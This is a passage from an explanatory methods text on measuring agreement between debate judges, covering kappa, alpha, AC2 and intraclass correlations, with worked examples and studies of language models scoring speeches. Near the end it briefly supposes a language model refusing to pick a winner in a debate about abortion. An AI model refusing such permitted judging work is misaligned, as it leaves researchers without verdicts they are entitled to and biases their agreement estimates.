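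Observed agreement (Po) is now the average weight over the debates. Chance agreement (Pe) is the average weight over every pairing of one of the first judge's scores with one of the second's. Weighted kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), as before.

In this invented example, three judges score ten debates.

| Debate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
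| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Judges B and C both match Judge A exactly on the five odd-numbered debates. On the other five, Judge B is usually one point away from Judge A, while Judge C is always at least two points away. Every judge uses each score twice, so Pe is the same for A and B as for A and C.

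| Weights | Pe | Po, A and B | Kappa, A and B | Po, A and C | Kappa, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nominal kappa is the same for both pairs, even though Judge B's scores are much closer to Judge A's than Judge C's are. Weighted kappa is higher for Judges A and B than for Judges A and C. For Judges A and C, it is lower than nominal kappa, because partial credit raises chance agreement as well as observed agreement. Near misses raise weighted kappa only if they are more common than expected by chance.

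Quadratic weights count each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores, so large differences matter much more than small ones. Judges A and B differ by one point on four debates and by two points on another, which accounts for half of their quadratic disagreement. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name the weights. Kappa with quadratic weights is closely related to the intraclass correlation.

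### Ordinal and interval alpha

Krippendorff's alpha handles graded scores by replacing the simple match-or-mismatch rule with a squared distance. The interval distance between scores c and k is (c − k)², which assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. The ordinal distance depends on how many of the panel's scores lie between c and k:

(n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

where n_c is the number of times the panel used score c, and the sum runs over every score from c to k. For Judges A and B, each score occurs four times, so all the steps are equally large and both versions of alpha equal 0.81. Nominal alpha is 0.41.

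The versions of alpha differ when the panel uses some scores more than others. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers give 40 scores that can be compared with another observer's: 9 ones, 13 twos, 10 threes, 5 fours and 3 fives. Before squaring, the ordinal distance from 1 to 2 is 11, while the distance from 4 to 5 is 4. Alpha is 0.74 with nominal distances, 0.82 with ordinal and 0.85 with interval. Recalculating from Krippendorff's counts shows that nearly all of the difference between ordinal and interval alpha comes from the fives. The observers never disagreed about the fives, and this agreement raises interval alpha more because interval distances place the fives further from the other scores.

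Interval distances are hard to justify if the numbers stand for phrases such as "agree" and "strongly agree", which may not be evenly spaced. An earlier edition of the handbook chapter, *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, allows only ordinal weights for purely ordinal ratings, since linear and quadratic weights require subtracting one score from another. But ordinal distances depend on how the panel uses the scale, so the gap between a 3 and a 4 can be large in one study and small in another.

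### A winner and a confidence as one score

Some judges name a winner and state how confident they are. A researcher can combine the two answers into one signed score, positive for Proposition and negative for Opposition. If confidence runs from 50% to 100%, the score is 2c − 100 for a Proposition win and 100 − 2c for an Opposition win, where c is the confidence in percent. A judge who is 60% confident that Proposition won scores +20, and one who is 55% confident that Opposition won scores −10.

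Putting a plus or minus sign in front of the percentage to show which side a judge chose works only if confidence starts at zero, and here it starts at 50%. Two judges who were each 55% confident in opposite winners would score +55 and −55, a gap of 110 points instead of 20.

Once the scores are signed, the researcher can use interval alpha, or weighted kappa if judges choose from a fixed set of confidence levels. Both statistics put the winner and the confidence on a single scale, so they add no extra penalty when judges name different winners. Scores of +20 and −10 name different winners but are only 30 points apart, while +90 and +10 are 80 points apart even though both judges chose Proposition. That may be reasonable for a study of how persuasive the arguments were, but it is less suitable if the verdict decides which policy to adopt. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the judge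 may be certain that the sides were equal or have no idea who won.

The signed score also assumes that judges express confidence in the same way. Geijer and colleagues make a similar point about rating scales in general, which is that a difference in scores reflects a difference in what raters saw only if they interpret the steps alike. Suppose two judges always choose the same winner, and each side wins half the debates. One judge is always 90% confident and the other always 60%. Kappa for the winners is 1, but quadratic-weighted kappa for the signed scores is 0.47. Publishing both values would show that the judges differ only in confidence.

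Krippendorff offers a bipolar distance for scales with two opposite ends. On a scale from −2 to 2, a one-step difference at either end counts about twice as much as one next to the centre. This suits judges who choose the extremes only when they have strong reasons. It still adds no extra penalty when judges pick opposite winners, since −1 and 1 are closer (0.25) than −2 and 0 (0.33).

### How language models scored 631 debate speeches

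Two reasonable measures of graded agreement can rank the same judges differently. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues found this when they compared 23 language models with human raters (*Debatable Intelligence*, 2025). The human scores came from the evaluation of Project Debater, an IBM system that debated people. For that evaluation, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues asked crowd workers to imagine themselves in a debate audience and read speeches without knowing who or what had produced them (*An autonomous debating system*, 2021). Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic.

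Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 of these speeches, which covered 76 topics and averaged 614 words. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and automated methods produced the other 479, in some cases by joining arguments that people had written. The judges rated single speeches, so their scores measure the quality of one side's opening rather than who won a debate.

Individual raters often differed by a point. In the *Debatable Intelligence* dataset, one speech received eight 4s, five 5s and two 2s. Among all pairs of these 15 ratings, 37% matched exactly, but 75% were within one point.

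No rater scored every speech, so Sternlicht and colleagues found pairs of people who had rated at least 50 speeches in common. They calculated weighted kappa for each pair and averaged the results. To test a model, they replaced one person's scores with the model's, recalculated kappa on the same speeches, did the same for the other person, and averaged again. Comparing the two averages shows whether a model agrees with a person as well as another person does.

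These kappas could be noisy because most pairs shared few speeches. The second measure, Kendall's Tau-C, therefore used all the speeches and compared each model's scores with the average of the 15 human ratings. It is a rank correlation, so it depends on whether the model and the human average rank any two speeches in the same order. A model can have a high rank correlation even if all its scores are too low.

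Some models matched the human level of kappa, and Qwen-72B exceeded it. Slonim and colleagues' article does not give a human kappa, and Sternlicht and colleagues present theirs in a chart. Exceeding the human level is less impressive than it sounds, because each person's score includes personal taste. Suppose taste causes as much variation in scores as real differences between speeches do. Two people would then have a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.50, while a model that always gave the average human opinion would have a kappa of 0.67 with each of them.

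Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly on both kappa and rank correlation. Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B had higher kappas than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, whereas rank correlation was generally higher for larger models. An exception was OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, which did comparatively badly. Asking for a short justification before the score slightly helped most of the larger models but made some of the smaller ones worse.

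Llama-3.1-8B also had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower rank correlation. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that models generally had higher kappas when their scores were distributed like human scores, even if they ranked the speeches less well. They suggest this is because kappa's chance correction depends on those distributions.

The formula for quadratic weights shows more exactly what happens. It simplifies to

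kappa = 2 × covariance / (V₁ + V₂ + D²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two judges' scores and D is the difference between their means. Suppose a person's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and so do those of two models. One model has a correlation of 0.8 with the person but scores 1.5 points lower on average, so its kappa is 1.6 / 4.25, or 0.38. The other has a correlation of only 0.5 but the same average as the person, and its kappa is 0.50. The model that is better at ranking speeches has the lower kappa.

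In this example, the chance correction reduces the penalty for low scores, because the 1.5-point difference adds 2.25 to both the observed squared disagreement and the squared disagreement expected by chance. Kappa still falls because the model's scores are further from the person's, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

The difference between the stronger models' scores and people's scores varied between speeches. Qwen-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. It therefore ranked the speeches in a similar order but put more distance between good and bad ones than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that stronger judges are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out extremes. Averaging could explain why the human scores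 for individual speeches were less extreme, but not the gap between the averages for GPT-2's speeches, because smoothing doesn't change the overall average for a group of speeches.

Good agreement on these speeches may not carry over to newer ones. Sternlicht and colleagues had five of the best model judges score 152 speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed. The model judges may have favoured GPT-4.1's tidy structure, especially as the human speeches were transcripts of recordings.

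Failed replies can also distort a weighted statistic. Sternlicht and colleagues recorded a score of −1 when they couldn't extract a rating from a model's answer, which happened mostly with smaller models. If a researcher leaves these codes in the data, a formatting error counts as a rating below 1. Against a human score of 4, a −1 has a squared distance of 25, compared with 9 for a score of 1.

### When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5

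Partial credit does not remove the prevalence problem. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a language model to extract and summarize the legal issues in Italian tax-court judgments. Two tax-law experts then scored, from 1 to 5, the results for 28 issues on several qualities, four of which are shown below.

| Quality | Exact matches | Within one point | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | AC2 |
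|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

For the form of the summary, the experts never differed by more than a point, yet both weighted kappas are negative. Only one set of scores fits the published averages and percentages. In it, both experts gave a 5 on 22 issues and never both gave a 4. The first expert gave a 4 and the second a 5 on four issues, and the reverse happened on two.

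The experts matched on 78.6% of issues, but judges giving 4s and 5s at the same rates as the experts would match on 80.6% by chance, so kappa is −0.11. Changing the weights does not change kappa, which depends only on the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Every disagreement is exactly one point, so any partial credit reduces both by the same proportion.

Kappa is also as unstable with so few 4s as it is with lopsided win-or-lose verdicts. If the second expert had given both of their 4s to issues that the first expert also scored 4, kappa would have been 0.63, so the negative value is weak evidence of disagreement.

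The experts' scores matched less often on the generality of the issue, but kappa was higher because the scores varied more. Quadratic kappa was lower than linear kappa because quadratic weights penalize the two issues on which the experts were more than a point apart.

### AC2 and the choice of weights

Piccioli and colleagues call the negative kappa a textbook case of the kappa paradox and rely instead on AC2, the weighted version of Gwet's AC1. AC2 uses the same weighted Po as kappa, but its chance agreement is

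Pe = T × (sum of p(1 − p)) / (K(K − 1))

where p is each score's share of all the ratings and T is the sum of the weights for all K² combinations of scores. With nominal weights, T equals K and AC2 is the same as AC1.

AC2 depends heavily on the weights. This table uses the experts' scores for the form of the summary. The last column gives the average AC2 after randomly shuffling each expert's scores among the 28 issues. Only the two weighted kappas and the AC2 of 0.98 are published figures, and the rest were calculated from the reconstructed scores.

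| Weights | Kappa | AC2 | AC2 after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Linear | −0.11 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | −0.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Experts who assigned the same scores at random would get an AC2 of at least 0.98, even though that value looks like nearly perfect agreement. The same problem can occur with AC1.

The coefficient also depends on the length of the scale, including scores that nobody uses. With quadratic weights, a one-point difference on a five-point scale gets 94% of full credit. Neither expert scored below 4, and if the scale had offered only 4 and 5, the same ratings would have given a coefficient of 0.74 instead of 0.98.

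The earlier edition of the handbook chapter favours AC2 but says there is no set method for choosing the best weights. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the scores, based on how much a one-point difference matters for how they will use the verdicts.

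## When should the intraclass correlation be used?

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for debates that judges score on a numerical scale. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between debates. If a study uses a panel's average score rather than any one judge's score, the ICC can also show how reliable that average is. Researchers use the name for several coefficients, though, and in an example from Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), these range from 0.17 to 0.91 for the same scores.

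### Where differences in scores come from

If every judge scores every debate, each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + debate effect + judge effect + residual

The debate effect is how far the debate's average score would be above or below the overall average if every possible judge scored it. The judge effect is how generously the judge scores in general. The residual is everything else, including a judge's particular reaction to one debate and inconsistency in the judge's scoring.

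If these effects are independent, their variances add up. With D for the variance between debates, J for the variance between judges and E for the residual variance, the basic ICC is

D / (D + J + E)

The intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between the scores that two randomly chosen judges give the same debate, because their scores share only the debate effect.

In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets, relabelled here as debates.

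| Debate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

An analysis of variance turns this grid into mean squares. The mean square for debates (MSD) is the variance of the six debate averages multiplied by the number of judges, or 11.24. The mean square for judges (MSJ) is the variance of the four judge averages multiplied by the number of debates, or 32.49. The residual mean square (MSE), which is 1.02, measures what remains after allowing for both sets of averages. Some residual variation also gets into MSD and MSJ, so it has to come out again:

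D = (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56

J = (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.24

E = 1.02

The judges rank the debates in much the same order, but the ICC is only 2.56 / 8.82, or 0.29, mainly because they use different parts of the scale. That difference accounts for about 60% of the variance.

### The six forms

Shrout and Fleiss describe three designs, each with one coefficient for a single judge's scores and another for the average of k judges' scores. In the formulas, n is the number of debates and MSW is the mean square within debates (6.26 here), which combines variation between judges with residual variation.

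| Design | Single-judge formula | One judge | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way: each debate has a different set of judges | (MSD − MSW) / [MSD + (k − 1)MSW] | ICC(1,1) = 0.17 | ICC(1,4) = 0.44 |
| Two-way random: the same judges score every debate and represent a larger population | (MSD − MSE) / [MSD + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSJ − MSE)/n] | ICC(2,1) = 0.29 | ICC(2,4) = 0.62 |
| Two-way fixed: the same judges score every debate and are the only judges of interest | (MSD − MSE) / [MSD + (k − 1)MSE] | ICC(3,1) = 0.71 | ICC(3,4) = 0.91 |

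The one-way form is for nested designs, where it estimates the same ratio as ICC(2,1), D / (D + J + E). Its value in the table is lower because the same four judges scored every debate, which makes the design crossed, and the one-way formula does not apply. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that in a crossed design the formula in effect subtracts J/k from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. The result can be negative if the judges' average scores are far enough apart.

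Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances behaves almost exactly like the one-way ICC because both ignore which judge gave which score. Alpha is 0.15 for the six debates.

### A judge who always scores one point lower

Suppose Judge A gives five debates scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Judge B gives the same debates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judges never agree on a score, but they agree perfectly on the order of the debates and the distances between them. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, so it leaves out the variance between judges and is 1. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it includes that variance and is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5), or 0.83.

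Absolute agreement matters if a fixed score decides the outcome. If a motion needs a score of 5 to pass, Judge A passes two of the five motions and Judge B passes one. Consistency is enough if the same judges score every debate and the researcher only wants to compare the debates. But if the judges later divide the debates among themselves, a debate's rank will depend partly on who scored it. Shrout and Fleiss therefore recommend ICC(2,1) when researchers pool scores from such a study.

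John Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate kind of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed. If one panel scores all the debates and a researcher correlates its average scores with, say, the length of the speeches, one judge's habit of always scoring a point lower doesn't affect the correlation.

The labels "random" and "fixed" have caused confusion because Shrout and Fleiss paired random judges with agreement and fixed judges with consistency. In 1996, McGraw and Wong separated the choice between random and fixed judges from the choice between agreement and consistency. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2022) that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat judges as fixed. Few studies include every judge who might have taken part, and if one did,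 there would be no wider group to generalise to. They would treat even US Supreme Court justices as random, since the court's membership changes. A specific language model that will judge every future debate is a better candidate for a fixed judge, at least until its developer replaces it.

Liljequist and colleagues find that the distinction does not change the single-judge formulas for agreement and consistency. They suggest calculating all three single-judge coefficients: one-way, agreement and consistency. If the values are close, the judges' average levels differ little. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the levels differ. In that case, the researcher should report both agreement and consistency and discard the one-way value.

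### From one judge to a panel

Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the variance between debates unchanged but divides the judge and residual variance by k. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average is therefore

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several judges' scores. With a single-judge ICC of 0.40, the average of six judges has a reliability of (6 × 0.40) / (1 + 5 × 0.40), or 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 judges. Because the single-judge ICC is only an estimate, Shrout and Fleiss advise planning from the lower end of its confidence interval. If the lower end were 0.25, a reliability of 0.80 would take 12 judges.

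The average of many raters' scores can be reliable even when each rater's scores are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Bayes in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 targets. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but Bayes drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23, calculated from the 0.90 with the Spearman–Brown formula).

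*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that when labels are averages of several ratings, researchers should report the reliability of the average rather than of a single rating. In WordSim, a set of word-similarity ratings, a single rating had an ICC of 0.590, which implies an ICC of 0.95 for the average of 13 raters.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Their 46 annotators graded search results, not debates, from 0 to 4 for how well each document met a query's needs. Each comparison pooled the top five results from each of two ranking systems for one query, and three annotators graded them without knowing which system had found which document.

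| What the figure describes | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's grade for a document | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.571 |
| One annotator's grade for a document | ICC(1,1) | 0.572 |
| Average grade for a document | ICC(1,k) | 0.802 |
| Two annotators' preferred ranking system | Observed agreement | 72.1% |
| Two annotators' preferred ranking system | Fleiss' kappa | 0.421 |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.80 for three annotators, close to the published 0.802, although some documents appeared in more than one comparison and so had more than three grades. The last two rows describe choices between two lists. Schmidt and colleagues calculated each annotator's preferred system from that annotator's own grades. Because the kappa of 0.421 describes these individual choices and 0.802 describes averaged grades for single documents, the gap between them does not show that annotators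 are better at grading than at choosing.

A similar problem affects *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), in which reviewers scored the output of AI systems. It reports an ICC(3,k) of 0.888 and an alpha below 0.667, and concludes that the reviewers had excellent relative consistency but only low-to-moderate absolute agreement. Some of the difference comes from averaging, because the ICC describes the panel's average score while alpha describes single reviewers. The average rank correlation between pairs of reviewers, which like the ICC ignores whether some reviewers score higher overall, was only 0.646.

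### Errors that judges share

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. If they are not, the ICC counts the errors that judges share as differences between debates.

Suppose 40% of the variance in scores reflects how well each side argued and 60% is error, but all the judges share half of that error, perhaps because they all overrate confident prose. Two judges' scores then have a correlation of 0.70, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for six judges. But the quality of the arguments accounts for only 53% of the variance in the panel's average, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 57%. Panels of language models are especially vulnerable to this problem, and human judges can create it by discussing their scores. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that ratings revised after such discussions no longer measure reliability between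 independent raters.

Averaging is also harder to justify when judges disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts took part in safety testing of mental-health AI. The ICC for their average ratings ranged from 0.223 to 0.556 across the factors they rated, which implies about 0.09 to 0.29 for a single expert. The lowest value was for "boundaries", and raising it to 0.80 would take 42 such experts by the Spearman–Brown formula.

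Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative, with a confidence interval from −0.244 to −0.160. The paper interprets this as systematic divergence, in which the other experts scored low when one scored high. The positive ICC suggests that the experts' scores still rose and fell together slightly from case to case. Both results would be possible if roughly 70% of the variance came from differences in the experts' average scores, because large differences of this kind can make alpha negative, as they can the one-way ICC.

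The paper traces the disagreements to different clinical frameworks. A larger panel would give a more stable average, but that average would be a compromise between frameworks, and perhaps no expert would accept it. The same could happen with judges who bring different moral principles to a debate.

### When debates are of similar quality

The ICC depends on both how much the debates differ and how well the judges score them. Suppose the judges' errors, including differences in generosity, have a standard deviation of one point in every study.

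| Standard deviation between debates | D | J + E | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |

The judges are equally accurate in all three rows. This effect, called range restriction, lowers the ICC for graded scores much as kappa falls when one side wins nearly every debate. Keeping only closely matched debates will lower the ICC, and adding a few very weak speeches will raise it.

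*When zero may not be zero* examined range restriction in grant review, after an earlier study had found zero reliability among reviewers of top-quality proposals. The paper used reviews of the complete range of submissions to two American organisations to show that a subset of proposals of similar quality will often produce a reliability estimate of zero. The earlier result was therefore weak evidence that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. It may still have fairly described how poorly they separated the best proposals from each other, which is what matters if funding depends on that choice.

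The same reasoning applies to debates. Geijer and colleagues relay a suggestion to use at least 30 varied cases and three raters, but the variety should resemble that of the debates the judges will later face. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend publishing all the variance components with the ICC, so that readers can see whether a low value comes from similar debates or from large errors, and can calculate the form of the ICC they need. The standard deviation of the errors is also useful on its own, because it stays at one point in every row of the table.

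### Weighted kappa and win-or-lose verdicts

With two judges, quadratic-weighted kappa is nearly the same as ICC(2,1). For the judges who are always one point apart, kappa is 0.80 and the ICC is 0.83. They differ because the sample is small. If the same five pairs of scores each appeared ten times, both would round to 0.80. In a large study, the choice between them is therefore mostly a matter of convenience, though the ICC extends more directly to panel averages.

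The connection also holds for win-or-lose verdicts coded as 1 for Proposition and 0 for Opposition. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are intraclass correlations under different analysis-of-variance models. Switching to the ICC therefore does not avoid the prevalence paradox. In the lopsided example where two judges agreed on 88 Opposition wins and 2 Proposition wins, the one-way ICC is 0.24 and kappa is 0.23.

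The consistency form, ICC(3,1), is harder to interpret with binary verdicts. In an earlier example, Judge A chose Proposition in 80 debates out of 100 and Judge B in only 30, all among those 80. The judges may have differed only in strictness. With graded scores, a constant difference in strictness leaves ICC(3,1) at 1. Here it is only 0.32, because a stricter standard changes some verdicts from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For the same verdicts, ICC(2,1) is 0.20, close to the Cohen's kappa of 0.19, and the one-way ICC and Scott's pi are both −0.01.

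The usual confidence intervals for the ICC also assume normally distributed effects, an assumption that fits poorly when verdicts are coded as ones and zeros. Ten Hove and colleagues mention models that treat each verdict as the result of an underlying continuous score. These models can allow for judges' different standards, but they add an assumption about scores that nobody observed.

Even where the ICC works tolerably for binary verdicts, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the share of judges who chose Proposition, not of the majority verdict. Two panels that favor Proposition 3–2 and 5–0 have different shares but the same winner. If a study uses only the winner, the researcher can test the majority verdict's reliability more directly by having a second panel judge the same debates and comparing the two panels' majority verdicts.

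## What if judges skip debates, call ties or see only one debate each?

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts for every debate, and the usual formulas for a crossed ICC require every judge to score every debate. Real panels often have missing verdicts. A judge may refuse to answer, give an unreadable answer or never receive the debate. Researchers can calculate Krippendorff's alpha from the remaining verdicts, but the result may be misleading if the missing verdicts would have differed from the others.

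### Alpha with missing verdicts

Suppose three judges give these verdicts on four debates, where P is a win for Proposition, O is a win for Opposition and a dash is a missing verdict.

| Debate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P |
| 2 | O | O | – |
| 3 | P | O | O |
| 4 | O | – | – |

Debate 4 drops out because its only verdict has nothing to pair with. The other three debates have eight verdicts, four for each side.

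Krippendorff's alpha still weights each ordered pair by 1/(m − 1), but m is now the number of verdicts that debate received. Debate 1 has six P–P pairs with weight 1/2, which add 3 to the P–P cell. Debate 2 has two O–O pairs with weight 1, which add 2 to the O–O cell. Debate 3 has two P–O, two O–P and two O–O pairs, all with weight 1/2, so it adds 1 to each of those cells.

| | P | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
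| P | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| O | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Observed disagreement is 2/8, or 0.25. Two verdicts drawn at random from the eight differ with probability 2 × 4/8 × 4/7, so expected disagreement is 0.571. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.571, or 0.56.

Other ways of handling the gaps give very different answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Alpha from every verdict that has a pair | 0.56 |
| Average of the three pairwise Cohen's kappas | 0.47 |
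| Alpha after deleting incomplete debates | 0.38 |
| Alpha with "missing" as a third verdict | 0.30 |
| Alpha with every gap filled by O | 0.66 |
| Alpha with every gap filled by P | 0.06 |

Deleting incomplete debates leaves only debates 1 and 3 and discards the agreement on debate 2. Deleting incomplete items would also discard agreement in Krippendorff's example with four observers and 12 items, lowering nominal alpha from 0.74 to 0.65 (calculated from the published ratings). It would remove every score of 5 as well, because the only item with that score had a missing rating.

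The pairwise kappas are 0.40 for Judges A and B, 0 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. Each comes from at most three debates, and their average depends on who skipped what. If Judge C had been the one to choose P in debate 3, the average would fall to 0.33, but alpha would still be 0.56. Sternlicht and colleagues limited this noise by using only pairs of raters who had at least 50 speeches in common.

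Filling the gaps means guessing the missing verdicts, but trying every possible guess can show the range of possible alphas. Alpha stays between 0.06 and 0.66 however these three gaps are filled. The range is wide because a quarter of the grid is empty.

Counting "missing" as a verdict usually makes agreement look too low. *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019) simulated two raters who classified 100 cases with a kappa of 0.80. When missing ratings counted as verdicts, randomly removing 10% of each rater's ratings lowered kappa by 0.24 on average, because a case with one missing rating counted as a disagreement. Dropping cases without two ratings caused almost no error, and de Raadt and colleagues recommend it. Alpha drops the same debates when there are only two judges, so it differs from deletion only for larger panels.

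A scoring rule can also fill in values that nobody thinks of as missing. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had graded students' written answers. If a grader decided that a student had not seriously attempted the task, the answer received the lowest value on every other criterion. Two graders who both made that decision would then automatically agree on all the other criteria. A debate study would have the same problem if judges gave zeros on every criterion whenever the debaters went off topic.

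### Why verdicts go missing

Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, describe three standard ways ratings can be missing. Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a server fails. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the gaps depend on something the researcher has recorded, such as the length of the debate. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on something unrecorded, such as the verdict the judge would have given.

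Alpha can be computed with all three kinds of gap, but it doesn't correct for any of them. Suppose three judges read 40 debates. They are unanimous in the 20 clear ones and split 2–1 in the 20 close ones, with each side winning half of each group. The table shows what happens if some judges skip debates but no judge changes a verdict.

| Which verdicts are missing | Alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
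| Two of the three verdicts in half the clear debates and half the close ones | 0.34 |
| Two of the three verdicts in half the close debates only | 0.56 |
| The minority verdict in every close debate | 1.00 |

Alpha stays the same when judges skip clear and close debates equally often. It rises when they skip only close ones, because the debates they would have disagreed about count for less or drop out of the calculation. In the last row, the judges appear to agree perfectly because every dissenter abstained.

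Warrens and colleagues simulated a milder version with two raters. Half of the cases were easier to agree on, and ratings of the harder cases went missing three times as often. Using only cases with both ratings made weighted kappa about 0.02 to 0.03 too high. The true effect may be larger. For one of their starting tables, they report an increase of 0.026 at the highest stated rates of missing ratings (15% for easier cases and 45% for harder ones), but those rates should raise kappa by about 0.08 if the two raters' gaps are independent.

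They also tested multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and averages the results. Its error was at most 0.015 in these simulations, but it used information about which half each case belonged to. A debate researcher would need similar information, such as a record of which motions are contentious.

Missing verdicts are less worrying when the researcher planned the gaps. Moons and Vandervieren distinguish classifications that were lost from those the researcher never requested. If the researcher assigns judges to debates at random, the missing verdicts should resemble the ones collected.

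Refusals can bias alpha because they may depend on the motion. De Raadt notes in her dissertation, *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, that raters may decline to rate something if the right category is missing or they don't understand a category. A judge who thinks a motion makes no sense has no suitable option if the ballot offers only Proposition and Opposition. A language model might also refuse to pick a winner in a debate about abortion but readily judge one about parking charges. If refusals are concentrated on motions that divide judges, alpha will overstate agreement across the full set of motions.

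A model may produce unreadable output more often on long or complicated debates, so these failures may be less accidental than they look. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used five model judges, each of which first had to pass a test on 30 synthetic items. At most 10% of a judge's first attempts could be unreadable, and every answer had to be readable within one retry. In the main experiment, the researchers calculated alpha from all available scores, but compared the five-judge ensemble with people only on items that all five judges had validly scored. The two results could therefore describe different sets of items. If each judge failed independently on 10% of items, all five would succeed on only 59%.

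Researchers also exclude some verdicts. Of the 400 people who completed the detective-debate study, Liu and colleagues excluded 31 for failing a story check or reading faster than 400 words per minute. Excluding careless judges is reasonable and will often raise agreement. However, participants took the story check after reading the debate, so a confusing debate could have caused more of them to fail. Publishing the number of exclusions for each debate would show whether this happened.

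### A tie is not an abstention

An abstention is usually best treated as a missing value, because the judge has not reached a conclusion about the debate. A judge who calls a tie has reached one, and the tie could be treated as a middle point between the two sides, a third category or a missing value, depending on what it means in the study.

Suppose two judges decide ten debates. Both choose Proposition in three, both choose Opposition in three, and both call a tie in one. They disagree on the other three, splitting once between Proposition and a tie, once between Opposition and a tie, and once between Proposition and Opposition. In the middle-point version, Opposition scores −1, a tie scores 0 and Proposition scores 1, and the distance between two verdicts is the squared difference between their scores.

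| How ties count | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle point | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Third category | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Missing value | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Treating ties as missing gives the highest alpha here because it removes two of the three disagreements. But if both judges had called a tie in the two debates where only one did, alpha would be 0.86 with ties as a third category and 0.73 with either other method. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the verdicts could therefore make agreement look better than it was.

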